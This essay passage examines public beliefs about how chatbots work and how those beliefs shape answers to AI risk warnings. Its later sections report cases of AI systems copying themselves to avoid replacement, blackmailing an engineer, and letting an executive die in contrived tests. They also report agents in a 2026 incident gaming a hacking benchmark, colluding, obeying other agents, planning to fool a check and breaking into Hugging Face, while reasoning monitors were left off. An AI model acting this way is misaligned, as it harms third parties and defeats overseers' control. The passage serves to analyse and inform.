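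The survey's introduction probably had the opposite effect, lowering agreement with the programming belief. It told respondents that some AI technologies can do what they need to do without human supervision, and that generative AI can produce "unique and original creations". These statements, which came from a university, come close to contradicting the belief. The 41.5 per cent who agreed with it either did so despite reading them or had skimmed the introduction.

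A bigger difficulty is that the word "tell" is ambiguous. Some respondents may have thought of programmers writing rules, and others of a user typing a request and a chatbot that does nothing until then. The second group could know that nobody programmed the answers. This is a reason to prefer Searchlight's 33 per cent as an estimate of the belief about code, since its question refers to programmers and rules. However, that question covers how AI learned to write, not whether it can act against its makers' wishes.

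The fifth row seems inconsistent with the first. If a machine can only carry out orders, one would expect people to blame whoever gave the orders. Yet only 11.3 per cent disagreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, while 41.5 per cent said that these systems only do what humans tell them. So at least 30 per cent of respondents said this and did not reject the idea of holding the systems responsible. Some may have meant that the companies that make the systems should be responsible. Others may not have connected the two statements, as people often don't when they answer a questionnaire.

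### Garbage in, garbage out

The sixth and seventh statements come closest to measuring belief in "garbage in, garbage out" as applied to prompts. Eighteen per cent agreed that a well-written prompt always yields the truth, and 15 per cent agreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it badly. Both statements imply that errors are the user's fault, and about half the sample rejected each.

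They do not exactly measure belief in the saying, which is that bad input gives bad output. These respondents were asked whether good input guarantees good output, and a person could believe the first and deny the second. They also don't cover the version about training data. The FrameWorks Institute's survey item does, but people who think only that poor data often does harm could agree with it too. To identify people who hold the strict belief, a pollster would have to ask whether a system trained on examples with mistakes could ever make fewer mistakes than the examples contain, which most people have never had a reason to think about.

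### The belief hidden in the correct answer

Neither American survey included a statement of the repetition belief. But a good many people who hold it may be among the 28 per cent in Searchlight's data whom Mishra counts as correct. They chose the answer that ChatGPT is "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", which someone who thinks of a chatbot as a glorified autocomplete would also choose.

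The question doesn't distinguish these people, who hold the first misconception Lin describes, from people who know that the same process also lets a model plan a rhyme or solve a new problem. Counting the 28 per cent as people who understand chatbots therefore overstates understanding by an unknown amount.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute (2025)* contains a better question. It offers four accounts of how language models generate text: by repeatedly predicting the next most likely word, by copying text they have been exposed to, by using search engines, or by following a complex set of strict rules. The last three correspond roughly to the repetition, lookup and programming beliefs. The researchers used the question only to check whether participants had understood an explanation of the mechanism they had just received, so we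 can learn little about the public from the answers. The intended answer, the first, is also slightly inaccurate because it leaves out sampling, which another question in the same quiz covers.

Respondents who have learned that chatbots copy text would still have to choose between copying and predicting, though many people probably think chatbots do both.

### What people say when nobody gives them options

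In 2023, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 users and asked them to draw how ChatGPT turns a question into an answer. Eight drew what the researchers called a "super searcher", which searches the internet or a database for keywords and combines what it finds. Six pictured a "stochastic parrot". Four treated the process as something like magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out.

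This last label is misleading here. The six people, all with technical backgrounds, explained that a single trained model produces each word in turn, based on the question and the words already written, with some randomness. That describes a language model well, and it doesn't imply that the model can only recombine its training text. A reader who saw only the label might think these six, the best informed people in the study, believed that chatbots only repeat what was put into them.

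The searchers' beliefs were harder to classify. One imagined rules that match keywords to databases taken from the internet, so he held both the lookup and programming beliefs. Another described a program that breaks the question down, looks for keywords in a database and then tries to "combine the answer". Given Searchlight's four options, she would presumably have chosen the database, although she did not think it contained the exact answer. A third thought that ChatGPT's knowledge would include other users' conversations.

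One man who used the chat in Microsoft's Bing search engine assumed that it searched the web and that people helped write the replies. He was partly right, since Bing's chat did search the web. He had told the chatbot about his brother, who had died, and it had asked him for more. "He wanted to know everything," the man said, as though someone had been on the other end. On Searchlight's form, he would have had to choose between the database and the person in the background.

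People may also explain two chatbots differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through booking a hotel with both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and draw where their data went. Participants had a simple, consistent picture of ChatGPT, which passed requests to another company's service, and more complicated, varied pictures of Gemini, where Google ran both parts. The study covered where data goes, not how chatbots produce answers. But if the same people drew different diagrams for two products that do the same job, a survey question about "AI" in general will average their separate views of each product.

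### Machines that think for themselves

Some people instead credit chatbots with judgement or a mind of their own. The Wisconsin figures cover part of this group. About a fifth of respondents agreed that generative AI can tell right from wrong, and about a quarter that it can tell true from false. Only 3 per cent agreed strongly with either.

*U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an older test of 20 true-or-false questions, which the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence wrote and the polling firm Echelon Insights put to 1,547 American adults. Their answers on whether AI can think for itself divided almost evenly between "true", "false" and "don't know". Asked whether AI can understand cause and effect, 43 per cent said it can and 32 per cent did not know.

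This test did let people say that they did not know, and about a third of them did so on both questions. That is well above the 24 per cent that blind guessing could explain in the Searchlight question. It suggests that some of Searchlight's respondents also had no firm view and chose the database because it sounded right.

The test also shows that answer keys can be unreliable. It marked 79 per cent of people wrong for believing that AI can write basic software by itself, which chatbots now do every day. Even at the time, according to the newsletter, Andrew Ng, who founded the company, was unsure of some of the answers. Experts would not all agree on whether an AI "can think for itself", and a person who answers "true" may only mean that it can work through a problem without help.

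The respondents may not have had chatbots in mind. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Only 3 per cent mentioned search engines, although many more think a chatbot works like one. Someone who pictures a film robot could reasonably say that AI thinks for itself, but that answer would tell us little about their view of ChatGPT.

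These opposite beliefs also depend on how the chatbot is presented. The study behind the four-option question above found that presenting language models as companions changes which mental capacities people attribute to them. A survey that introduces a chatbot with a friendly name and a first-person greeting may therefore record more belief in its mind than one that introduces it as a program. The share of people who attribute feelings or understanding to chatbots depends partly on how the question is asked, as does the share who hold the lookup belief.

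Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31 per cent used them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems. People can confide in a program without thinking it is conscious, as the man who told Bing about his brother shows. The survey also measured how human-like people found their conversations, but not how they thought chatbots produced answers. Most respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on facts but trusted online search more on most topics, which suggests that they do not treat the two as the same thing.

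### Whether users know more

Mishra reports that frequent chatbot users were more likely to know that AI systems learn from large amounts of text. But when asked what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question, regular users answered almost the same as everyone else. Among regular users, 27 per cent chose guessing the next words, against 28 per cent of everyone, and 44 per cent chose the database, against 45 per cent. Users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (49 per cent against 52 per cent).

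The last gap is too small to be meaningful. The survey's margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample, but nearer 6 points for the roughly 690 respondents (about 30 per cent) who used chatbots at least sometimes. Users and non-users seem to have been equally likely to know and, more notably, half of the users did not know.

Zhang and colleagues' study of 19 people points the same way. Four of the eight participants who used chatbots every day held the "magic" picture, and none of the less frequent users did. Technical background mattered more than frequency of use, since six of the nine participants who had one described the process correctly and none of the other ten did. The sample is too small to do more than illustrate that using a chatbot gives people little information about how it works. The screen shows a question and an answer, which would look the same if a database, a script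 or a person had produced them.

People can be good at getting useful answers from chatbots without knowing where those answers come from, so confidence in using chatbots doesn't show that someone understands them. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about half of American adults used chatbots, and about five in six of those users were at least somewhat confident in their ability to use them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that frequent users and self-described experts had views on AI policy much like those of people who scored badly on its quiz. That comparison is about opinions, so it doesn't prove that the self-described experts knew little.

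Surveys that recruit online may also struggle to find people who do not use chatbots. Nearly 93 per cent of Enock and Margetts's British sample had tried one, and 89 per cent called their own digital skills good or very good. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58 per cent of British adults had tried one. A comparison of users with non-users in a sample like theirs would include about 150 non-users, all of whom had signed up to answer questions on a website.

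## How the beliefs are used to answer warnings about AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools so that it can do long tasks on a computer.) The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, expected OpenAI to pay heavily in court for the break-in. He added in passing that the agents "actually do what they are programmed to do" (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The journalist Eoin Higgins similarly wrote that the agents had coordinated "as they were instructed to do", but he dismissed the warnings that followed as panic (Higgins, 2026, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*).

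Both remarks express the programming belief. If a machine does only what people tell it to do, it cannot escape their control, and they are to blame for whatever it does. Marcus drew the conclusion about blame, and Higgins mostly the one about control.

The table lists the consequences of each of the four beliefs for someone who holds it consistently. "Documented" means somebody has publicly drawn the conclusion from the belief or something close to it. "Inference" means the conclusion follows from the belief by reasoning alone.

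| Belief | Error and bias | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Mistakes are bugs that somebody wrote and can fix (inference) | The system obeys its user, so the user is the danger (documented) | The system cannot act against its makers, who are liable for any harm (documented) |
| Lookup | Answers are as reliable as the archive, so invented facts are hard to imagine (inference) | A chatbot gives out only what someone has already published, so it adds little to a search engine (inference) | An archive does not act, so the warning makes no sense (inference) |
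| Repetition | The system passes on the errors and prejudices in its text (documented) | It can mass-produce familiar propaganda (documented) but cannot help with anything new (inference) | Lies and threats are lines from old texts, so they are no cause for alarm (documented) |
| Garbage in, garbage out | Bad answers come from bad data, so clean data would cure them (documented) | Unskilled users get poor help, so only experts are dangerous (inference) | A system trained on human writing cannot outdo the people who wrote it (inference) |

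A documented cell in the table means only that at least one person has drawn that conclusion. Samuel drew the reassuring conclusion about loss of control in 1960. Bender, Gebru and colleagues started from a view close to the repetition belief and warned about prejudice and extremist recruitment. People who blame bad data for the unfairness of the American health-cost algorithm follow the reasoning in the last row.

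The row on the lookup belief is based entirely on inference, although that belief was the most popular answer in Searchlight's survey. Many people who hold it evidently do not draw all the conclusions it implies, since they also know that a confident answer can be wrong.

All four beliefs give people a reason to reject warnings about loss of control, but only the lookup belief makes it hard to imagine a chatbot being wrong. Someone who reasoned consistently from any of the other three would accept that chatbots can be wrong or unfair, but would dismiss the idea of losing control of them before looking at any evidence.

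### Shutdown and blackmail tests

In 2024 and 2025, researchers put models into invented situations in which someone was about to replace them, and some models tried to prevent it. One answer to the resulting alarm is that the researchers told the models to do this. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes this argument at length, comparing two stories that famous speakers told about AI with the transcripts of the tests.

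The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the older story, about GPT-4, on American television. In his version, GPT-4 had to solve a captcha, one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and told him that it was a person with impaired vision. The transcripts show that the researchers had told the model to hire somebody. They had also given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card, and reminded it midway that it could not solve captchas. OpenAI's published account left out these details, and Harari's story closely matches that account. Quanta Magazine, which checked the story, later had to correct its own description of how the researchers had guided the model.

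The lie about poor eyesight did come from GPT-4. The essay argues that the excuse was statistically likely because the web contains many complaints about captchas from visually impaired people. This is probably true. But the worker believed the excuse and did the job, and he would have been just as deceived if the model had invented it from nothing.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the second story in July 2025. He said researchers had told a chatbot that they would replace it with a version on another server, then found that it had copied itself there. He concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". The essay's writer consulted the transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's prompt told the model to advance renewable energy in the long term, at all costs, because nothing else mattered.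 A planted company email said that the firm was replacing the model because the firm no longer wanted this goal, and explained how the model could copy itself. The writer concluded that the chatbot did not care about being shut down until "a human told it to care".

Hinton told the writer that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, so they may have been discussing different tests. The Apollo transcripts are still convincing evidence against the idea that a chatbot spontaneously developed a wish to live, because the researchers supplied the goal and the means of escape and pushed the model hard to combine them.

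Hinton told the writer that any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it, so his argument doesn't depend on a spontaneous wish to survive. A model that copies itself so that it can go on promoting renewable energy fits that description rather well. The reply "They told it to" answers the claim that the model had its own reasons, but it doesn't answer the risk claim, which concerns a system that carries out an instruction in ways its owner doesn't want. In Apollo's story, the company had changed its mind, and the model acted on the old instruction against the company's wishes. Wiener's bottle factory does the same with its order to maximise production.

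Anthropic's blackmail tests used a lighter instruction. In May 2025, Fortune described a scenario in which Claude Opus 4's only real options were to threaten to reveal an engineer's affair or to let him replace it with a newer model. According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, the prompt told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. That instruction does not mention blackmail, although the researchers had supplied the material for it.

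The results depended heavily on the scenario. Claude resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement did not. Anthropic also reported that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any. The 84 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a chatbot in an ordinary office would blackmail someone.

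The prompt was not the whole cause, however. Anthropic later gave the same test to models from several companies, and Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates from 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A more extreme version gave the models a chance to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. In Willison's summary, Claude Sonnet 3.7 never let the executive die, GPT-4.5 did in 7 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 did in 22 per cent, and every other model did in at least half. "They told it to" does not explain why models given the same test behaved differently. The differences must come from the models, and so largely from how their developers trained them.

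Another reply is that the models were only playing a part in obvious fiction. But Willison quotes a finding that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be unreliable, as Claude's explanation of its arithmetic showed.

Anthropic, which ran the test, called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived" and said that it did not expect anyone to set up current models in that way. The sceptics and the company therefore largely agree on how likely such behaviour is in daily use. The tests show that some models will behave this way under pressure, and that replacing the model can stop the behaviour.

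The essay quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as a critic of Hinton's argument, but she does not think that role-playing would make the systems safe. She said that if they had access to someone's bank account, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and open only to AI agents, launched on 28 January 2026. Within three days more than 150,000 agents had registered. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", a point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence.

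A skeptic could reply that people wrote the posts, or that the models were repeating science fiction. These replies are easy to confuse, but someone who gives the first denies that the agents acted on their own, while someone who gives the second accepts that they did but denies that it matters.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects the early investigations into human authorship on Moltbook. The security firm Wiz found that the site's supposed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media showed that a flaw in the site let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for many years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so he was discrediting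 evidence that might have supported its warnings.

Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, then tried to measure the human share from the timing of posts. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at a fairly steady rhythm, while an owner who keeps prompting it will break the rhythm. Li calculated for each account

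CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another after gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 15.5 hours. Both have an average gap of four hours, but the first has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2 and the second a CoV well above 1. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

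Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell in the autonomous group, 54.8 per cent in the human-influenced group and the rest in between. Li also looked for the origins of six widespread phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four started with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the platform's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

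Timing is an indirect sign of human influence, since an irregular account might run on an unreliable computer. Li tested the timing measure using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agent back in by hand. Nearly 88 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, against 37 per cent overall, which suggests that those accounts had attentive owners. But a separate measure, based on wording such as promotional phrases, was unrelated to timing. Li takes this to mean that the two measures capture different kinds of human influence, though it could also mean that one of them captures very little. An owner can also influence a post without writing it, for example by telling an agent to write about machine consciousness.

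*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the more lasting kind of influence, in which an agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, with varying degrees of freedom, so that the agent works "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". This is close to the programming belief, and it is a fair description of Moltbook. It also leads to a warning about misuse, since people got round the site's checks on agents to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents.

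The reply that "people wrote it" rebuts the claim that a machine society had spontaneously turned hostile, at least for the posts that made the news, but it doesn't show that a site full of agents with careless owners is safe.

The science fiction reply is very plausible but harder to test, because nobody has traced the posts back to particular stories in the training data. Novels and films about machines that wake up and resent their makers are common, and they are relevant to a model asked to post as an AI among AIs. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) comes close to this reply in suggesting that the site may be a "thin simulacrum of human online behavior", though it leaves open that agents have social habits unlike ours. Li found that 93.8 per cent of comments were direct replies to a post, with almost no conversation below them.

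If a model would write "I am conscious" whether or not it was, the sentence is no evidence that it is. The reply that chatbots only repeat their training text is therefore a good answer to people who read the posts as reports of an inner life. It is a weaker answer to the claim that such a model is dangerous, because where a behaviour came from doesn't limit what it can do. A model that has learned from thrillers how a cornered machine behaves can act the same way by issuing commands, which have real effects if the software around it carries them out. Research on emergent misalignment found something similar, when models began to behave like the villains in their pretraining text. Most of what spread from Moltbook was talk, so the reply answers most of the alarm about it.

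### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the agents acted on other people's computers. Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside a technical report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research.

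OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with reduced safeguards to see what its models could do. Each task names one weakness in a piece of software, which the model must use to obtain a hidden string of characters. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it obtained the string any other way. Some tasks had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

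OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and apart from each other. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared internal service, and others found it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. Some had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and their reasoning logs show that they assumed a second check would reject strings obtained this way. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how that check worked so as to trick it. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so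 the agents gained nothing on their score by breaking into another company's servers.

These two accounts contradict Higgins's statement that the agents coordinated as instructed. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", and METR's researchers found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent, rather than a person, then instructed it to continue by posting the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it did.

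Something close to Higgins's claim is true. OpenAI trains some models to share work with other agents, and it believes that the unauthorised messages began as a generalisation of that training. It also found that one of the training runs for the main model reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which became more frequent during the run. People caused this behaviour, as they did with the boat that circled for points, but they had also tried to prevent it.

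Higgins makes a better point about how little METR could examine. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions, which did not cover the quality of its safeguards. The researchers spent six days on its premises, had no access to the main model, and relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and they say that it made errors and could have misled them without their noticing. These limits call for caution about details such as the number of agents with a particular motive. They cast little doubt on the main facts, because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were involved.

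John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised a different doubt. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he calls the affair mainly a public-relations story. He says OpenAI is openly telling people that its technology is dangerous while implying that it is powerful and deserves investment. OpenAI has used alarming language about its products since GPT-2 in 2019. But Thickstun doesn't deny the break-in. He says language models are getting good at finding security flaws, a skill people can use both to break into systems and to protect them. He is criticizing OpenAI's framing of the incident, which can be self-serving even if the incident is real.

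Other critics said the real failure was human. Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, put it this way: "The danger is real, but the failures were human." Her *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI had seen warning signs months earlier and had not acted on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the same failure, based on OpenAI's technical report. Marcus quotes a New York Times report that two employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly.

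OpenAI's own findings support these critics. The company had software that monitors a model's reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. In a later experiment, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

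This answer fully explains who is to blame, but it doesn't rebut the warning. People who warn about loss of control generally expect it to happen because a company in a hurry ignores its own staff. The same facts can still support the more hopeful conclusion that OpenAI already had measures that would have worked.

The incident also persuaded some people that the argument was over. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though nobody can measure that distance. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. However, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been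 active on the message board for some hours joined the attack, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of a few unusual agents.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

Many readers first learned of the two reports from an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Wright (2026), in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, describes the essay as the story of three AI "civilizations" that rose and fell. According to Olson, Patel also wrote that agents "sacrificed" themselves, formed a "conspiracy" and suffered a form of "death".

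Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, replied on social media, and *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints much of his reply. Seth argued that agents feel nothing, cannot die, and follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". Taken literally, this repeats the usual mistake of the programming belief, since OpenAI's programmers wrote no code for attacking Hugging Face. The comparison with water is more accurate, because water can also do damage that nobody intended. Seth still took the danger seriously, saying that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that the incident showed a need for much better testing and containment.

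He objected that Patel's language would mislead people about causes. What people believe about the cause affects how they respond. Someone who thinks the agents wanted freedom will look for signs of rebellion. OpenAI attributes what happened to impossible tasks, training that rewarded cheating, and agents that trusted one another's messages too readily, so it is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

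Patel's defence was that the behaviour is difficult to understand without words for intention and collaboration. He has a point too. METR's report never mentions civilisations, but it describes agents that assigned work, gave one another orders and volunteered for risky experiments, and it would be very hard to read without such verbs.

One way to settle a particular case is to rewrite the sentence without the feelings and see what remains. "Agents sacrificed themselves for the swarm" becomes "some agents ran experiments that ended their own runs, after messages from other agents asked them to". This removes the loyalty and the death but keeps the fact that matters for safety, that messages from one agent could get another to give up its own task. Nothing remains of "The agents deserve rights because they suffered" after the same rewrite, and a warning that depended on the suffering would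 fail too.

The Nation's article says plainly that agents are not living beings and cannot feel excitement, and it still argues for aggressive regulation. Researchers have run experiments to test whether wording of this kind changes what readers believe.

### Doubts that do not need the beliefs

Hinton's argument about survival assumes that an agent with any goal will also seek resources, power and its own preservation. Mitchell says this assumption about intelligence is not really correct. If someone asks her for a cup of coffee, she says, she doesn't try to gather all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop her. Her objection doesn't depend on believing that someone programmed the behaviour or that chatbots only repeat text.

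The July incident offers some support to each side. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials because these might be useful later, which is roughly what Hinton's argument predicts and what a person fetching coffee would not do. But other agents gave up their own runs to gather information for the group, so not all of them acted to preserve themselves. A defender of Hinton's argument could reply that survival matters to an agent only as far as it serves the goal. That position is consistent, but it makes the argument less useful for predicting how any given agent will respond to being switched off.

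Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, holds the more radical view that a language model cannot care about anything, including its own survival. He works in a tradition that explains minds by the way living things maintain themselves. A cell has to keep rebuilding its own membrane, so some things are good for it and others bad. What a language model writes has no effect on whether the model continues to exist. Di Paolo can accept every finding about planning and problem-solving and still hold this view. If he is right, a chatbot's plea for its life expresses no concern, but the chatbot could still do harm, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had nothing at stake in his sense either.

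Several of the best-known sceptics are in a similar position. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, regard AI as a "normal technology" like electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread slowly, as organisations learn to use it, and they think people can keep control with familiar tools such as monitoring, limited permissions and security engineering. Their view doesn't depend on a chatbot being a database. OpenAI says its monitoring would have caught the agents in the July events if anyone had switched it on. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite this as evidence that ordinary controls work, though their opponents can reply that companies under commercial pressure leave them off.

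Emily Bender, who co-wrote the parrot paper, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that prophecies of AI doom and promises of AI abundance are two forms of the same hype, and that both draw attention away from harms people already suffer, such as surveillance and worsening conditions at work. Bender does hold that language models have no access to meaning, but this argument doesn't depend on that belief. It could be correct even if every statement in METR's report is true, because it is about which harms deserve the public's attention. Its weakness is that a break-in at a real company is also a harm that has already happened, and it began with a large firm's negligence, which is the kind of thing Bender and Hanna want people to notice.

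Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence, because he thinks they lack an adequate model of the physical world and cannot plan well enough within it. He also holds that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. If he is right, warnings that depend on scaling today's models far beyond human intelligence are wrong about how such systems would be built, and perhaps about the danger. His argument applies much less to harms that present systems could cause. The agents in July broke into a server without needing to understand the physical world, and nobody who studied their logs has found evidence that they wanted to dominate anyone.

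## Whether people who understand chatbots better worry more or less

Mitchell, LeCun and Di Paolo doubt some warnings about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with misunderstanding chatbots. Doubt among the wider public may have a simpler cause, which is that people dismiss the risk because they think a chatbot only repeats what people put into it. If that is right, it makes four predictions:

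1. People who hold one of the four beliefs see less risk in AI than people who do not.
2. The gap is widest for loss of control and small for error and bias, since only the lookup belief makes a wrong answer hard to imagine.
3. Groups that know more about AI worry more, unless something else about them pulls the other way.
4. An explanation that changes someone's belief also changes their level of concern.

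The fourth prediction matters most because the others could hold even if the beliefs had no effect. For example, worry might lead people to read and learn more about AI.

The hypothesis also has less to explain than one might expect, because few people dismiss the risks of AI altogether. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that only 14.4 per cent of American adults thought AI would be "not at all" or "mostly not" risky for society, while 48.6 per cent put it in the top two categories. But the question did not specify a kind of harm, so someone who had never considered loss of control could still choose "very risky" because of fake videos or lost jobs.

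### Education and exposure

In the Wisconsin survey, concern about AI did not rise with education. Among people with a high-school education or less, 48.3 per cent put AI in the top two risk categories, compared with 49.2 per cent of those with some college and 48.1 per cent of those with a four-year degree. This suggests that either schooling does not teach people how AI works, or knowing how it works does not make them worry more.

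Graduates expected more benefit from AI but were no less worried about it. The share who expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society rose from 20.8 per cent in the least educated group to 27.8 per cent among graduates, and support for federal funding of AI research rose from 35.2 to 54.5 per cent. Education is a poor measure of how well people understand chatbots, though, because a degree in law or nursing may not cover how models are trained or what their weights are.

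*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports Pew's survey of February 2026, includes a slightly closer measure, how much people had heard or read about AI. Among people who had heard a lot, 39 per cent expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 41 per cent of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were more often positive (20 per cent against 13) and less often unsure (8 per cent against 16). Asked how AI would affect them personally, 31 per cent of each group were negative, but among those who had heard a lot, positive answers were 12 points more common and unsure answers 12 points less common. People who hear more about AI seem readier to give an opinion, and the extra opinions are mostly favourable.

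Comparisons between groups give mixed results. Adults under 30 had heard more about AI than older people and were the most pessimistic, with 48 per cent expecting a negative effect on society, against 35 per cent of those aged 65 and over. This fits the hypothesis, since older people in the Searchlight data were more likely to think that programmers write the rules. Part of the gap arises because older people more often said they were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, the figures are about 52 and 44 per cent.

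But men had also heard more about AI than women, and they were less pessimistic (36 per cent against 43). People on higher incomes and Asian Americans were less pessimistic too. Sixty-eight per cent of Asian adults had heard a lot about AI, the highest share of any group, but only 24 per cent expected it to be bad for society. These groups differ in many ways besides what they know, so none of the comparisons is strong evidence for or against the hypothesis.

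People may also hear a lot about AI without learning much about how it works. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models and health from December 2022 to December 2024. The material was mostly positive and became more so. It rarely explained that these models generate text, and the risks it mentioned were usually about poor information. Someone could follow this coverage for two years and still think that a chatbot looks up its answers, even while knowing that some of them are wrong.

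### Less knowledge and more willingness

Tests are a better measure of understanding, and the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used them in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. According to ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*, an advertising-industry summary, "literacy" in this work means objective knowledge about AI, and "receptivity" means interest in having AI carry out tasks. In data from several countries and six further studies, people who knew less were typically more receptive. Four surveys had shown that people expected the opposite.

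The less people know about AI, the more readily they accept it. This appears to support the hypothesis, but Tully and colleagues explain it differently. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. Longoni notes in summarising the work that the link between knowing less and accepting AI changed for tasks that people do not think require such qualities.

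Awe is nearly the opposite of the four beliefs, since a person who thinks a chatbot copies its poems from a database has no reason to find them magical. But a knowledge test would give a low score both to that person and to someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings. Combining the two kinds of mistake in one score could hide an effect of either one, so "AI literacy" is an imprecise measure for testing the effects of the four beliefs.

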